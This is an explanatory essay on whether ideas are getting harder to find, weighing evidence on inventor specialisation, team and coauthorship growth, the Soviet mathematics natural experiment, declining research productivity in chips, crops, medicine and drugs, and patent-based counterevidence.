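The patent records end in 1999, so someone who patented in 1975 had 24 years to appear in them again, while someone who patented in 1996 had only three. Inventors who take longer to patent again are more likely to have changed field, by about 2 percentage points for each extra year. Because the records include only short gaps between patents for inventors late in the period, they make those inventors look more specialised than they were.

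To remove this bias, Jones uses only pairs of patents filed within three years of each other and each granted within three years of filing. This gives every inventor the same time to reappear, but the usable period ends in 1993. The correction reduces the apparent decline by about a third, from 9.4 to 6.4 percent per decade before other adjustments.

The corrected figure covers solo inventors who patent often, a group that changed as more inventors joined teams. Those who still worked alone may increasingly have been people whose inventions needed only one kind of knowledge. In that case, solo inventors would change field less often even if no individual's expertise had narrowed.

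### Which inventors formed larger teams?

The average US patent had 1.73 inventors in 1975 and 2.33 at the end of the 1990s, a rise of 35 percent. Teams grew in all 36 technical fields, fastest in organic compounds and slowest in clothing and textiles. Only about a tenth of the rise came from a shift towards the technologies and countries where teams were already large.

Ownership made a much bigger difference. Jones finds that teams grew by about 0.39 inventors per decade on patents owned by US non-government organisations, mostly companies, but by only 0.05 on patents the inventors still owned themselves. Yet specialisation rose faster among these independent inventors than among inventors in general. Narrower expertise alone does not seem to produce larger teams, perhaps because independent inventors have no colleagues nearby to work with.

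Older patents also suggest that organisations matter. Hartog, Gomez-Lievano and colleagues (2024) digitised records of 1.6 million US patents and studied those from 1856 to 1945 in *Inventing Modern Invention*. Teamwork began to rise sharply in the early 1920s, and almost all of the increase between 1920 and 1945 came from firms and their new research laboratories. Before then, family ties had played a larger part in bringing co-inventors together.

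A steady accumulation of knowledge would not easily explain why teamwork rose sharply in a single decade. Hartog and colleagues propose that the growth of knowledge had spread expertise across more people, and that the industrial laboratory made it easier to coordinate them. On this account, the burden of knowledge created a need for teams, but when teams spread depended on how firms organised research.

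### Comparing deep and shallow knowledge

Many things changed between 1975 and 1999, so Jones also compares patents from the same year, using the tree of citations behind each one. If a patent cites three others, and each of those cites four more, its tree has 15 patents so far. Counting all the patents in the tree, as far back as the records go, gives a rough measure of how much earlier knowledge the invention builds on.

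Jones takes the logarithm of this count, so that a few very large trees don't dominate, and compares it with the average for patents from the same year. In the simplest version of the analysis, a patent whose tree is one standard deviation larger than average has about 0.15 more inventors than a patent with an average tree, while one whose tree is one standard deviation smaller has almost the same number.

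Team size rises faster with tree size as trees get larger. Jones writes that among very deep trees, an increase of one standard deviation in tree size goes with one more team member. But the fitted curve becomes that steep only at about seven standard deviations above the average, where there can be hardly any patents. Tree size and the year of the patent together account for less than 3 percent of the variation in team size.

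The link with specialisation is weak too. When the citation tree behind a solo inventor's first patent is one standard deviation larger, the inventor is about 0.7 percentage points less likely to change field. The difference is 1.8 points in data from 1985 to 1993, when the trees reach further back. The records contain no citations from patents issued before 1975, so the measure is noisy, which tends to hide a real relationship.

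Jones finds that larger teams cite slightly fewer patents, so citing more does not explain their larger trees. A more serious problem than citation habits is that the tree counts patents rather than hours of study. If firms in some industry patent every small variation on a product, the trees there will be very large, but a newcomer may not have much to learn. The test is therefore better evidence that teams are larger in crowded areas of technology than that they are larger in difficult ones.

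### Authors per scientific paper

Teams writing scientific papers also grew, over a longer period. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) cites earlier counts showing that during the second half of the twentieth century, teams grew in 170 of 171 fields of science and engineering, all 54 in the social sciences, and 24 of 27 in the arts and humanities. Even in mathematics, the share of papers with more than one author rose from 19 to 57 percent.

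Thelwall and Maflahi (2022), in *Research coauthorship 1900–2020*, extended the count to 88 million articles and found that coauthorship had grown in all 332 of the narrow fields they examined. In 1900, single authors wrote most papers in nearly every broad field. By 2020, most broad fields averaged at least four authors, and immunology and microbiology averaged six.

These averages are geometric means, which limit the influence of giant collaborations. If nine papers have two authors each and a tenth, from a particle physics team, has 2,862, the ordinary average is 288 authors, while the geometric mean is about four.

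Newer figures also show that the typical paper has more authors than it used to. Across the fields combined in *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025), the average number of authors per paper rose from about four in 1991 to eight in 2024, and the median rose from three to five. A few giant teams could have raised the average but would hardly have changed the median. The years since 2022 are harder to interpret because Matsui (2026), in *Return of the solo author*, finds that the long decline in solo papers stopped and partly reversed after ChatGPT's release.

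### What happened when Soviet mathematics reached the West

An ideal test would suddenly give some researchers more to learn while leaving others unaffected. The collapse of the Soviet Union came close to this. Soviet mathematicians had needed official permission to travel, publish abroad or read foreign journals, so much of their work was unknown in the West. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before a Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet scientists had done a lot of work on such problems.

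The Soviets were much stronger in some subfields than in others. Agrawal and colleagues compared the three subfields with the most Soviet papers relative to American ones, including Fourier analysis and partial differential equations, with the three that had the fewest. They left out every paper with a Soviet author, so new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not affect the result.

| Authors per paper | 20 years before 1990 | 20 years after | Increase |
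|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet-rich subfields | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Soviet-poor subfields | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

The Soviet-poor subfields show roughly what would have happened without the new knowledge. If teams in the Soviet-rich subfields had also grown by 23 percent, they would have averaged about 1.65 authors. They actually averaged 1.78, which is 8 percent more. A regression that adjusts for subfield and year also gives 8 percent.

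The gap between the two groups was stable for two decades before 1990 and then began to widen. The widening took about eight years to become statistically significant. The burden of knowledge could explain the delay, because established mathematicians had already chosen their specialties and only newcomers could train differently. But the delay also left more time for something else to have caused the widening.

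Agrawal and colleagues also measured specialisation, by counting the subject codes under which each mathematician had published in the previous five years. After 1990 this number fell by about 7 percent more in the Soviet-rich subfields than in the Soviet-poor ones. Among mathematicians five years into their careers, the gap was 6 percent. When the same individuals are followed over time, the gap is only about 1 percent, so most of the narrowing came from a change in who was publishing. This is what one would expect if people choose their breadth mainly while they train.

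### How far the Soviet result can be trusted

The Soviet Union's collapse made Soviet mathematics more accessible, but it also allowed Soviet mathematicians to emigrate. Borjas and Doran (2012) find that their arrival reduced the output of American mathematicians whose research overlapped with theirs and pushed some of those Americans into lower-ranked institutions. Mathematicians who fear for their jobs may collaborate more to spread their risks, even if they have no more to learn than before.

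Agrawal and colleagues answer this with papers in Japanese journals, since no migration of Soviet mathematicians to Japan is documented. Teams in the Soviet-rich subfields grew by an extra 7 percent there too. The published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), adds that the effect outside the United States was unrelated to how many Soviet scholars had settled nearby. These findings make job competition a less likely explanation, but they don't rule it out, because mathematicians compete for posts internationally.

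A bigger weakness is that the main comparison uses only six subfields. The extra growth falls to about 5 percent when the three most Soviet-rich subfields are compared with all the others, and the relationship is no longer statistically significant when all 33 subfields are ranked by Soviet strength. Partial differential equations and Fourier analysis also have many practical uses, so the cheap computers of the 1990s may have encouraged collaboration there more than in the study of commutative rings, one of the Soviet-poor subfields.

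Agrawal and colleagues calculate that the new knowledge accounts for about 24 percent of the growth in team size in the Soviet-rich subfields. They don't call this a minimum, because researchers may cope more easily with a gradual accumulation of knowledge than with a sudden release, and because the share may be smaller in sciences that depend on expensive equipment.

The study is still the best evidence that new knowledge can cause larger teams and narrower expertise, but it does not show that mathematics slowed down as a result. The Soviet results gave mathematicians more to learn but also more to build on, and team size does not show which effect was larger.

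### Authorship customs and pressure to publish

Papers may have more authors partly because researchers have become more generous with credit. In *Shifting norms in scholarly publications*, Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth (2025) analyse 17 million papers from 2000 to 2024. They divide the credit for each paper equally among its authors and find that output per author fell. They suspect that "gift" authorship, or naming people who contributed little, is a significant cause, though they accept that the work of running large teams may also contribute. A heavier burden of knowledge could also lower output per author if each paper now takes more expertise to produce.

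Pressure to publish gives researchers a reason to share credit, and astronomy shows how this can raise their paper counts. Astronomy papers had about one author each until 1960 and about ten in 2025, according to *Demographics and growth of the astronomy and astrophysics community* (2026). The number of papers published each year divided by the number of authors fell from more than 2 in the nineteenth century to 0.3. But with ten names on each paper, the average astronomer still appears on about three papers a year, and so would look more productive than before to a hiring committee that counts papers.

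Longer papers explain only part of this. Pages published per astronomer fell from about 8 in 1977 to 4 in 2025. Astronomers may be doing more work for each page, or some of the added authors may have done little of it.

Neither looser customs about sharing credit nor pressure to publish explains the patent evidence well. Naming someone who did not contribute to an invention can put a US patent at risk, so companies have a reason to be careful about whom they name. Looser customs also cannot explain why solo inventors change fields less often, because their patents carry only one name. Pressure to publish might keep academics in familiar fields where they can produce papers quickly, but it is a less plausible explanation for independent inventors.

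### Shared equipment and cheaper communication

A telescope or particle accelerator costs too much for one person and takes many people to run, which probably explains much of the growth of teams in astronomy and physics. Such equipment cannot explain the growth of teams in mathematics, or in the social sciences, where the share of papers with more than one author rose from 17.5 percent in 1955 to 51.5 percent in 2000. It also doesn't explain why specialisation rose fastest among independent inventors, who are the least likely to share a large laboratory.

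Cheaper travel, telephone calls and email are harder to dismiss, because they could explain both larger teams and narrower specialists. If a biologist can more easily find a colleague who knows statistics, she has less reason to learn it herself, so people would specialise more even if the frontier of knowledge had not moved. Agrawal and colleagues reply that there is no obvious reason why communication would have become cheaper for the Soviet-rich subfields in particular just after 1990. That helps defend their own result, but it doesn't establish how much cheaper communication contributed to the general trend.

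The length of training also helps to separate the two explanations. Cheaper communication should let people rely on colleagues and train for less time, whereas a growing burden of knowledge should make them train for longer. Training lengthened for much of the late twentieth century, which favours the burden of knowledge. But American doctorates have become shorter since the mid-1990s while teams have kept growing, so cheaper communication fits the evidence from this later period at least as well.

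## Does a unit of research effort yield less than it did?

Narrower expertise and larger teams would matter less if a given amount of research still achieved as much as it used to. Bloom and colleagues (2020) tested whether it does, using cases with decades of data on both progress and research effort. In most cases they measured progress by the growth rate of a single outcome, such as the number of transistors on a chip.

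### An equation for producing ideas

Research productivity may depend on how far a technology has already advanced. Bloom and colleagues express this as follows:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−θ) × S

A is the level of the technology, S is the number of effective researchers and α (alpha) is a constant. Research productivity is everything that multiplies S, which is α × A^(−θ). The exponent θ (theta) measures diminishing returns. (Bloom and colleagues call it β, but that letter has a different meaning in Benjamin Jones's model.)

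Each doubling of the technology divides research productivity by 2^θ. If θ is 0, a fixed number of researchers can sustain the same percentage growth forever. If θ is 1, research productivity halves with each doubling, and if θ is 2, it falls to a quarter.

To keep a technology's growth rate constant, research effort has to grow θ times as fast as the technology. If θ is 2, for example, a technology that improves 3 percent a year needs 6 percent more researchers every year.

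### The price of Moore's law

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This is growth of about 35 percent a year with continuous compounding, or 41 percent from one year to the next. Bloom and colleagues find that the pace held from 1971 to 2014, while the research effort behind it rose more than 18-fold:

| | 1971 | 2014 |
|---|---|---|
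| Growth in transistors per chip | 35% a year | 35% a year |
| Effective researchers (1971 = 1) | 1 | 18 |
| Research productivity (growth divided by researchers) | 35 | 1.9 |

An 18-fold fall is about 4.2 halvings, since 2^4.2 is roughly 18. Over 43 years, that is one halving every ten years or so. The number of transistors doubled about 21 times in the same period, so θ is 4.2 divided by 21, or 0.2. Each doubling took only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before, but over 21 doublings this compounds to an 18-fold increase.

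The 18-fold figure is at the high end. It includes all the R&D of specialised chip firms such as Intel, although only about a tenth of Intel's patents in the 2010s were for semiconductors. As Guzey, Rischel and colleagues point out in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, the increase drops to 8-fold when Bloom and colleagues use each firm's patents to estimate how much of its research was on semiconductors, and count only that share. That would lengthen the halving time to about 14 years.

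Guzey and colleagues then show that a few more assumptions could eliminate the rest of the increase. For example, half of the remaining research might be about other uses of semiconductors, such as solar cells, and the most talented engineers might have left for software companies. They present this as a hypothetical and think it very unlikely that the effort stayed constant. The drop to 8-fold is much better supported, because it comes from patent data.

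The equation also assumes that twice as many researchers produce twice as much growth. If researchers duplicate each other's work, as they do in Jones's model, that duplication causes part of the fall. With a crowding strength of 0.5, output rises with the square root of the number of researchers, so 18 times as many would achieve only 4.2 times as much. Chip ideas would then have become 4.2 times harder to find, and duplication would explain the rest of the fall.

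### Crops, diseases, firms and the whole economy

US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, according to Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2019) in *Online Appendix to “Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?”*. Meanwhile, the economist Matt Clancy reports in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, research effort on corn and soybeans rose more than 20-fold if it includes only breeding and genetic engineering, and about 6-fold if it also includes work on pesticides and fertilisers. But their yields grew no faster. For cotton and wheat, research effort and yield growth both stayed roughly constant during long periods.

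The effort figures for single crops are less precise than they look. Surveys of how private breeding research was divided among crops cover only eight of the years between 1960 and 2001, and Bloom and colleagues interpolated the others. Interpolation errors could easily change a 6-fold increase to a 4-fold one, but are unlikely to eliminate the increase.

To measure research productivity in medicine, Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates from a disease and divided them by the number of scientific papers or clinical trials on it. Productivity fell for cancer and heart disease, by factors between 1.2 and 25.3 depending on the disease and the measure of effort, though it held steady or rose in some periods, mostly before 1990. Paper counts are a weak measure of effort because scientists under pressure to publish may divide the same work into more papers.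 Counts of clinical trials avoid this particular problem.

Chips, crops and diseases might be unusual cases, so Bloom and colleagues also studied publicly traded US companies. They compared each firm's research effort with its growth in sales, market value, employment and sales per employee. Research productivity fell for most firms from one decade to the next, though it rose for some. Clancy reports that Boeing and Hünermund found a similar decline in Germany and a much steeper one in China. But many things besides research affect sales, and growth often slows as a firm matures, so these figures probably exaggerate the decline.

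Across the US economy, research productivity fell 41-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s. Most of the decline comes from a 23-fold rise in research effort, and the rest from total factor productivity growth, which fell by nearly half. At this rate of decline, the United States would have to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant.

The decline also survives a change in how research effort is measured. The expansion of universities may mean that the average graduate is less talented than before. If so, graduates' pay understates how much the cost of equally talented researchers has risen, and research effort has grown less than it seems. To allow for this, Bloom and colleagues repeated their calculations with researchers' wages rising one percentage point a year faster:

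| Case | Period | Change in research productivity per year | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | −5.8% | 0.2 |
| Corn, breeding research only | 1969–2009 | −8.9% | 6.4 |
| Corn, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | −5.2% | 3.8 |
| Cotton, including crop protection | 1969–2009 | +2.3% | −1.7 |
| Firms, by sales | Three decades | −10.1% | 1.0 |
| Firms, by sales per employee | Three decades | −3.4% | 0.8 |
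| Whole economy | 1930–2015 | −4.1% | 2.5 |

### Why the decline is faster in some cases

When an outcome grows at a steady rate, research productivity falls exactly as fast as research effort rises. Much of the variation in the table therefore reflects how quickly governments and companies increased their research budgets. Research productivity fell much more steeply for corn breeding than for cotton largely because research on corn increased much more.

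Guzey and colleagues see this as a flaw. They argue that if economists choose a unit in which past progress was steady, only the number of researchers can affect the result. This is a fair reason not to treat the annual rates as pure measures of how hard ideas are to find. A company might expand its laboratory because its market has grown, not because its problems have become harder. But the steady progress is still informative, because a large increase in research could have produced faster growth and did not.

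The measured decline also depends on which research is counted. For corn, research productivity falls 8.9 percent a year when only breeding research is counted and 5.2 percent when crop protection research is included, although the yields are identical. The narrower definition can overstate the growth of research effort if companies have moved money from pesticides to genetics.

Technologies also improve by very different amounts in the same time. Research productivity fell at broadly similar rates for chips and corn, but the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 20 times over the period, while corn yields did not quite double once. A doubling therefore makes further progress much harder in corn than in chips. A θ of 3.8, from the broader measure of corn research, means that doubling yields cuts research productivity by a factor of 14, while doubling transistors cuts it by about 13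 percent.

Physical limits may explain part of this difference. Corn yields rose mostly because farmers grew plants closer together. Clancy notes that a corn plant in Iowa produced about as much in 2020 as in 1963, but farmers now fit more than twice as many on an acre. Engineers also packed transistors more tightly, but they could keep shrinking them, whereas a corn plant still needs light, water and soil.

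### The falling number of drugs per billion dollars

In 2012 Scannell and colleagues reported that the number of new drugs approved per billion dollars of R&D, after inflation, had halved about every nine years since 1950. They called this decline Eroom's law, which is "Moore" spelled backwards. The OECD describes the same trend as a doubling of the real cost of a new drug about every nine years. At that pace, a budget that produced 100 drugs in 1950 would have produced about one by 2010.

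The trend is surprising because many of the steps in finding a drug became far cheaper over the same period. Chemists could make and test many more compounds, and biologists could sequence DNA at a tiny fraction of the earlier cost. Scannell and colleagues proposed four main causes of the decline:

- New drugs have to improve on a growing collection of good old ones, many of which are now cheap generics. The paper compares this to a music business in which every new song has to be better than the Beatles, while the Beatles' records are free.
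- Regulators tighten their requirements after each safety scandal and rarely relax them afterwards.
- Companies tended to add staff and money in the hope of being first, which raised costs more than output.
- Companies put too much faith in molecular biology and mass screening, and moved away from older methods such as testing compounds in whole animals.

The first of these resembles fishing out, since earlier successes leave fewer easy improvements. But regulation and overspending can raise the cost of a drug even if good ideas are as easy to find as ever. Bloom and colleagues add a possible cause from Akcigit and Liu, who suggest that companies increasingly repeat each other's dead ends.

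Scannell has since focused on predictive validity, or how well a laboratory test predicts what a drug will do in patients. The National Academies' *A Conversation with Dr. Jack Scannell, CEO of Etheros Pharmaceuticals Corp* describes it as perhaps the main bottleneck. Cheaper screening may not help, as an invented example shows. If 10 of every 1,000 compounds would work in patients, and a laboratory test passes 9 of them along with 50 that would not, companies have to run clinical trials on about 6.5 compounds for each success. Screening ten times as many compounds produces more successes but leaves that ratio unchanged. A better test that passed the same 9 good compounds but only 10 bad ones would cut it to about 2.1.

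The decline seems to have stopped for a time after 2007. In the online appendix, Bloom and colleagues measure research productivity as drug approvals per effective researcher. It fell 11-fold between 1970 and 2007, then partly recovered, so that the overall fall by 2014 was only 5-fold, even though research effort had risen 9-fold. Approvals in 2014 and 2015 were among the highest on record. In 2020 Scannell himself co-wrote *Breaking Eroom's Law*, which argued that the trend had reversed in about 2010.

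There is less evidence for more recent years. The consultancy Capgemini claims that approvals per billion dollars kept halving every nine years through 2024, but this is hard to reconcile with the recovery. If the old trend had continued from 2007, approvals per billion dollars would have fallen about 40-fold between 1970 and 2024. By 2014 they were down 5-fold, so they would have had to fall by another factor of eight in ten years. More likely, the long-run average still slopes downwards, but the steady halving ended more than a decade ago.

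Counts of approvals also give a minor addition to a crowded class of drugs the same weight as a cure. Only two or three of each year's new drugs become commercial successes, according to Bloom and colleagues. If drugs have become more valuable on average, the count overstates the decline. Partly for this reason, the main study measured medical progress in years of life instead.

### Steady amounts or steady percentages?

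The liveliest dispute about these results is over how to measure research productivity. US corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre a year from 1980 to 2008, while agricultural research effort stayed roughly constant. Clancy explains in a review for the OECD that because yields rose from about 100 bushels per acre to about 150, annual growth slowed from 1.5 percent to 1 percent. Research productivity therefore fell by a third under Bloom and colleagues' definition, which uses percentage growth, but did not fall when measured in bushels.

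Bloom and colleagues accept that ideas have no natural unit. They chose percentage growth as their measure because growth models use it, and because living standards in countries such as the United States have grown by a fairly steady percentage for more than a century. In their September 2021 reply to Guzey and colleagues, they argued that growth by a fixed amount each year supports their case, because if even that requires ever more research, growth by a constant percentage must be harder still.

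Guzey and colleagues answer that some ideas produce proportional gains and others produce fixed ones. A better layout might shrink every transistor by 10 percent. A thinner coating might remove a fixed width from each one, so its effect on how many fit on a chip would depend on how wide the transistors already were. They also object that the study measures progress inconsistently. It measures medical progress in added years of life, on the grounds that life expectancy rises by steady amounts, but it measures crop yields in percentages although they rise by steady amounts too.

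The inconsistency is real, but it does not always favour Bloom and colleagues' conclusion. The medical results already use fixed amounts, and they still show a decline. Guzey and colleagues reply that extra years of life may get harder to add because the risk of death climbs steeply with age. They calculate that medical research productivity rose slightly between 1975 and 2006 if each added year requires a growing number of ideas. That assumption may be reasonable, but it builds the growing difficulty of saving lives into the definition of an idea, so the calculation cannot rule out that saving lives has become harder.

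A related objection is that nobody should expect constant percentage gains. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* notes that chip density had doubled 25 times since the early 1970s, to about 32 million times its original level. The next doubling would add 32 million times the original density, so it is hardly surprising that it takes 25 times as many researchers as the first one did, a figure from an early draft of the study.

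Clancy replies that the number of effective researchers reflects spending on equipment as well as people. If salaries rise from $20,000 to $80,000 after inflation, a budget for 1,000 effective researchers rises from $20 million to $80 million. If half the money goes on equipment, each laboratory can buy four times as much, and it may also be better equipment. In growth models, a fixed quantity of these real resources produces a fixed number of ideas. A constant number of effective researchers should therefore produce more ideas every year, and under certain assumptions the increase is just enough to keep percentage growth constant, but the data contradict that prediction.

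The equation shows which results depend on the yardstick. Multiplying both sides by A gives the yearly gain in absolute terms:

yearly gain = α × A^(1−θ) × S

Each researcher adds the same amount every year if θ is 1, more as the technology advances if θ is below 1, and less if θ is above 1. Research productivity can therefore fall in percentage terms while rising in absolute terms, but only if θ is between 0 and 1.

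For chips, where θ is 0.2, measuring growth in amounts instead of percentages reverses the conclusion. Guzey and colleagues calculate that research productivity rose about 64,000-fold between 1971 and 2014 if each idea adds a fixed number of transistors. For firms' sales, where θ is 1.0, research productivity measured in amounts shows almost no change.

The whole economy has a θ of 2.5, so its research productivity falls whether growth is measured in percentages or in amounts. TFP grew about fourfold at most over the period, which would reduce the 41-fold decline in percentages to about a 10-fold decline in amounts. That decline is consistent with the observation by Guzey and colleagues that US TFP has grown along a straight line since 1950. Straight-line growth would mean constant research productivity only if research effort had been constant, and it rose enormously.

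The conclusion from the 1980–2008 corn example depends on how research effort is measured. Effort was flat across US agriculture as a whole, but research on corn itself rose many times over, so bushels gained per effective corn researcher fell sharply. Neither measure is clearly right, since corn breeders use general plant science as well as their own results.

The evidence on farming as a whole is also mixed. The USDA Economic Research Service's *Is U.S. Agricultural Productivity Growth Slowing?* found no long-term slowdown through 2008, even though public research funding was growing more slowly. In *Is technological progress in US agriculture slowing?*, Clancy finds a slowdown relative to constant percentage growth and suggests that stagnating research budgets may be one reason. Any part of the slowdown that budgets caused is not evidence that each unit of research achieved less.

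Percentage gains show whether a fixed research effort can keep an economy growing at its usual rate, and apparently it cannot. Absolute gains are closer to what a farmer gets from another year of research, and by that measure some research has remained productive.

### Could the measures be missing progress?

Research often has goals that these outcomes leave out. Chip designers have worked to reduce energy use as well as to shrink transistors, and a crop that resists pests may save a farmer money without producing more grain. If a growing share of research goes to such goals, the studies count more and more effort without measuring its results.

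Clancy agrees that this probably exaggerates the decline, but doubts that it could account for all of the decline. For research productivity in corn to have stayed constant, the share of research that improves yields would have had to fall by 83 to 95 percent. For chips, the share devoted to packing in transistors would have had to fall from 100 percent in 1970 to about 5 percent in 2015, or to about 12 percent using the lower estimate of chip research.

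A more serious problem with the single cases is that they leave out new technologies. Research on the horse and cart ran into diminishing returns, but engineers then invented the car. Bloom has acknowledged in an interview that progress in individual areas obviously slows, and that the real question is whether enough new fields appear to make up for it. Yields and transistor counts cannot show whether they do. The medical and firm figures partly can, because antibiotics, chemotherapy and gene therapy all save years of life, and a company can raise its sales by inventing something entirely new.

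The broadest test is total factor productivity (TFP), which Guzey and colleagues consider useless as a measure of innovation. US TFP fell by about 2 percent between 1973 and 1982, while the number of transistors on a leading chip rose from 3,500 to 134,000. Italy's TFP was lower in 2019 than in 1970. Free services such as Wikipedia add little to measured output and may reduce it when they replace products people used to buy.

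These examples show that TFP can be badly wrong about a particular decade or country. But mismeasurement could explain the whole long-run decline only if TFP had missed an enormous amount of growth. If innovation added even 1 percent a year to US productivity in the 1930s and research productivity stayed constant, a 23-fold increase in research effort would mean that innovation was adding 23 percent a year by the early 2000s. It is hard to believe that free internet services and other unmeasured improvements raised productivity at anything like that rate.

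## How much of the fall is due to the burden of knowledge?

In Jones's sample, inventors' average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Over four decades, that rate would delay the start of a career by about 2.6 years, or 7 percent of a 36-year career from age 29 to 65. Bloom and colleagues find that research productivity for computer chips fell 18-fold, or 94 percent, over roughly the same length of time, so later starts can explain very little of that fall.

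Even 7 percent is probably too high. Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort mostly leaves out people who are still studying, so a later start more directly reduces the number of researchers at work. Ritter notes in *What Does It Mean for Science to Slow Down?* (2026) that this number has grown a lot, even after a discount for longer training.

If the burden of knowledge explains much of the fall, it must therefore act mainly through narrower expertise and larger teams. We can roughly estimate how much these might add. Solo inventors changed field about 6 percent less often with each decade, which compounds to a 22 percent drop over four decades. Suppose that their breadth shrank by the same amount, and that the number of ideas people have is proportional to their breadth. The number of inventors per patent rose 35 percent in 24 years, which would be 64 percent over four decades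 at the same rate. Suppose also that each added inventor does as much work as the others.

| Effect of the burden | Change over four decades | Research needed per advance |
|---|---|---|
| Later start | 7% shorter career | × 1.08 |
| Narrower expertise | 22% less breadth | × 1.28 |
| Larger teams | 64% more people per patent | × 1.64 |
| All three | | × 2.3 |

On these fairly generous assumptions, the burden of knowledge more than doubles the research needed for each advance, but an 8-fold fall remains unexplained. If the total fall is only 8-fold, as in the lower estimate for chips, about a 3.5-fold fall remains unexplained.

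Chip designers may have far more to learn than the average inventor, so the true effect could be larger. But narrower expertise could explain the whole gap only if doubling a person's breadth multiplied their ideas more than 600-fold. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* that Jones links inventors' ages and team sizes to economic growth only through a model, not in the data.

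### Do companies get fewer patents for their money?

Fort and colleagues also question whether ideas have become scarcer. If companies had plenty of good ideas but stopped using them, growth would slow, and Bloom and colleagues' method would wrongly indicate a shortage of ideas. Ritter similarly says that the Bloom paper, despite its title, is mainly about whether science is slowing down.

To find out where the problem lies, Fort and colleagues test separately whether research still leads to patents and whether patents still lead to growth. Their data link US patents to Census Bureau records of nearly all private employers outside farming from 1977 to 2021.

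Research spending in these records roughly tripled after inflation, while growth in sales per worker stayed fairly flat. Research productivity fell by about two-thirds when measured by the method of Bloom and colleagues, but patents per dollar of R&D rose by about half.

Many earlier studies relied on companies listed on the stock market, and patents per dollar did fall among those companies. But their share of US patents dropped from 63 to 55 percent as smaller firms and firms outside manufacturing patented more. Studies of listed companies alone therefore leave out a growing share of US patents.

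Fort and colleagues also followed individual firms over time. In the late 1970s, a firm that raised its R&D by 10 percent tended to get about 2.5 percent more patents. By the 2010s, a firm that did the same tended to get 4.6 percent more.

One of their results points the other way. They checked 18 combinations of patent and research measures for a decline in patenting that firms' own research could not explain, and found a clear decline in only two. But one of those two is the most familiar, which pairs ordinary patents with R&D spending.

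The rise in patents per dollar also casts doubt on the largest number in the rough calculation. If bigger teams had made each patent take 64 percent more research, patents per dollar should have fallen. Either the added inventors cost little, or something else made patents cheaper.

### What happens between a patent and growth

Growth in a firm's patents is still associated with growth in its sales per worker. Between 1977 and 1982, sales per worker grew 1.2 percentage points faster at firms whose stock of patents grew 10 points faster. Between 2012 and 2017, the difference was 3.7 points. The part of growth in sales per worker not explained by patents, firm size or firm age rose until the early 1990s and then declined steadily.

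Total sales show the same pattern. Patenting firms' sales grew about 12 percent between 1982 and 1987, and about 6 percent between 2012 and 2017. Fort and colleagues attribute 4 percentage points of the earlier growth and 2 points of the later growth to the firms' own new patents. Factors other than patents and employment added 8 points in the first period and subtracted 1 in the second.

Most of the slowdown therefore seems to arise after invention. Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may benefit less than before from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at shutting rivals out. Many American firms have also moved production abroad, and the data cover only their US sales.

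If growth per researcher is the constraint, policies that add researchers, including artificial ones, should help. The Economic Innovation Group, a think tank where Goldschlag works, questions whether adding researchers would be enough if the constraint is something else.

The sales figures also point to a weakness in the argument. Firms were spending far more on research by the 2010s, yet the growth that came from their patents did not rise. Fort and colleagues reply that more patents a year need not mean faster growth in the stock of patents. If a firm with 100 patents adds 10, its stock grows by 10 percent. Once it has 300, adding 15 increases the stock by only 5 percent.

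This reply returns to the dispute over amounts and percentages, because patents per dollar can rise while percentage growth per dollar falls. The stock of US patents grew faster over the period, but it would have had to grow nearly three times as fast to keep up with research spending. Fort and colleagues have good evidence that companies still turn research into patents, but not that a constant research effort could sustain constant growth.

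### Are today's patents worth as much?

The companies may also be patenting smaller steps. A carmaker that once described a new engine in a single patent might now file three, for the injector, the valves and the control software. Patents per dollar would then triple with no increase in invention. The incentive to patent has also changed. Software became easier to patent in the 1980s and 1990s, for example, so a company could obtain more patents for the same work.

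Fort and colleagues try to allow for this by counting citations from other firms, and by counting "breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from that of earlier patents but resembles that of later ones. Citations per dollar of R&D rose, then levelled off in the last decade of data. Breakthroughs per dollar surged during the computer and internet boom, then fell, but ended above their starting level.

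Neither measure settles the question. A patent can receive more citations simply because more patents come after it. The breakthrough score compares each patent with the average for its year, so it would miss a decline in originality that affected all patents equally.

The stronger reply is that patents are still connected with growth, which they would not be if they had become trivial. But this evidence compares firms, and a patent that helps one company take customers from another could keep its value to the owner while adding less to the economy.

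### Higher returns that don't last

In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) avoid the problem of patent quality by comparing firms' research spending directly with the productivity of their US factories. Between 1977 and 1991, twice as much R&D was associated with about 0.7 percent higher productivity the following year. Between 2008 and 2018, the difference was about 1.3 percent. Assuming that research loses 15 percent of its value each year, they estimate that the yearly return on a dollar of accumulated research rose from 8.8 cents to 23.5 cents.

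With returns this high, companies should keep investing in research until the next dollar barely pays for itself. Returns have stayed high, which suggests that some cost of doing research has risen. Ando and colleagues find that interest rates and taxes on research have fallen, and that scientists' pay has not risen relative to other people's. They conclude by elimination that research now loses its value sooner, because rivals replace its results with something better. For example, Nokia stopped developing low-end smartphones when Apple and Google had better products.

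Ando and colleagues estimate that the share of a firm's research that becomes obsolete each year rose from 12.3 percent to 31.5 percent. They infer this from how firms cut R&D when rivals spend more. A company with $100 million of useful research would once have had to spend $12.3 million a year to maintain it, and would now have to spend $31.5 million. With obsolescence this fast, more research could produce little extra growth even if each project worked as well as ever.

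The estimate is indirect and imprecise, and the later figure could plausibly be anywhere between 17 and 46 percent. Ando and colleagues also use revenue to measure productivity, so research that lets a firm charge higher prices may appear to have improved its production methods.

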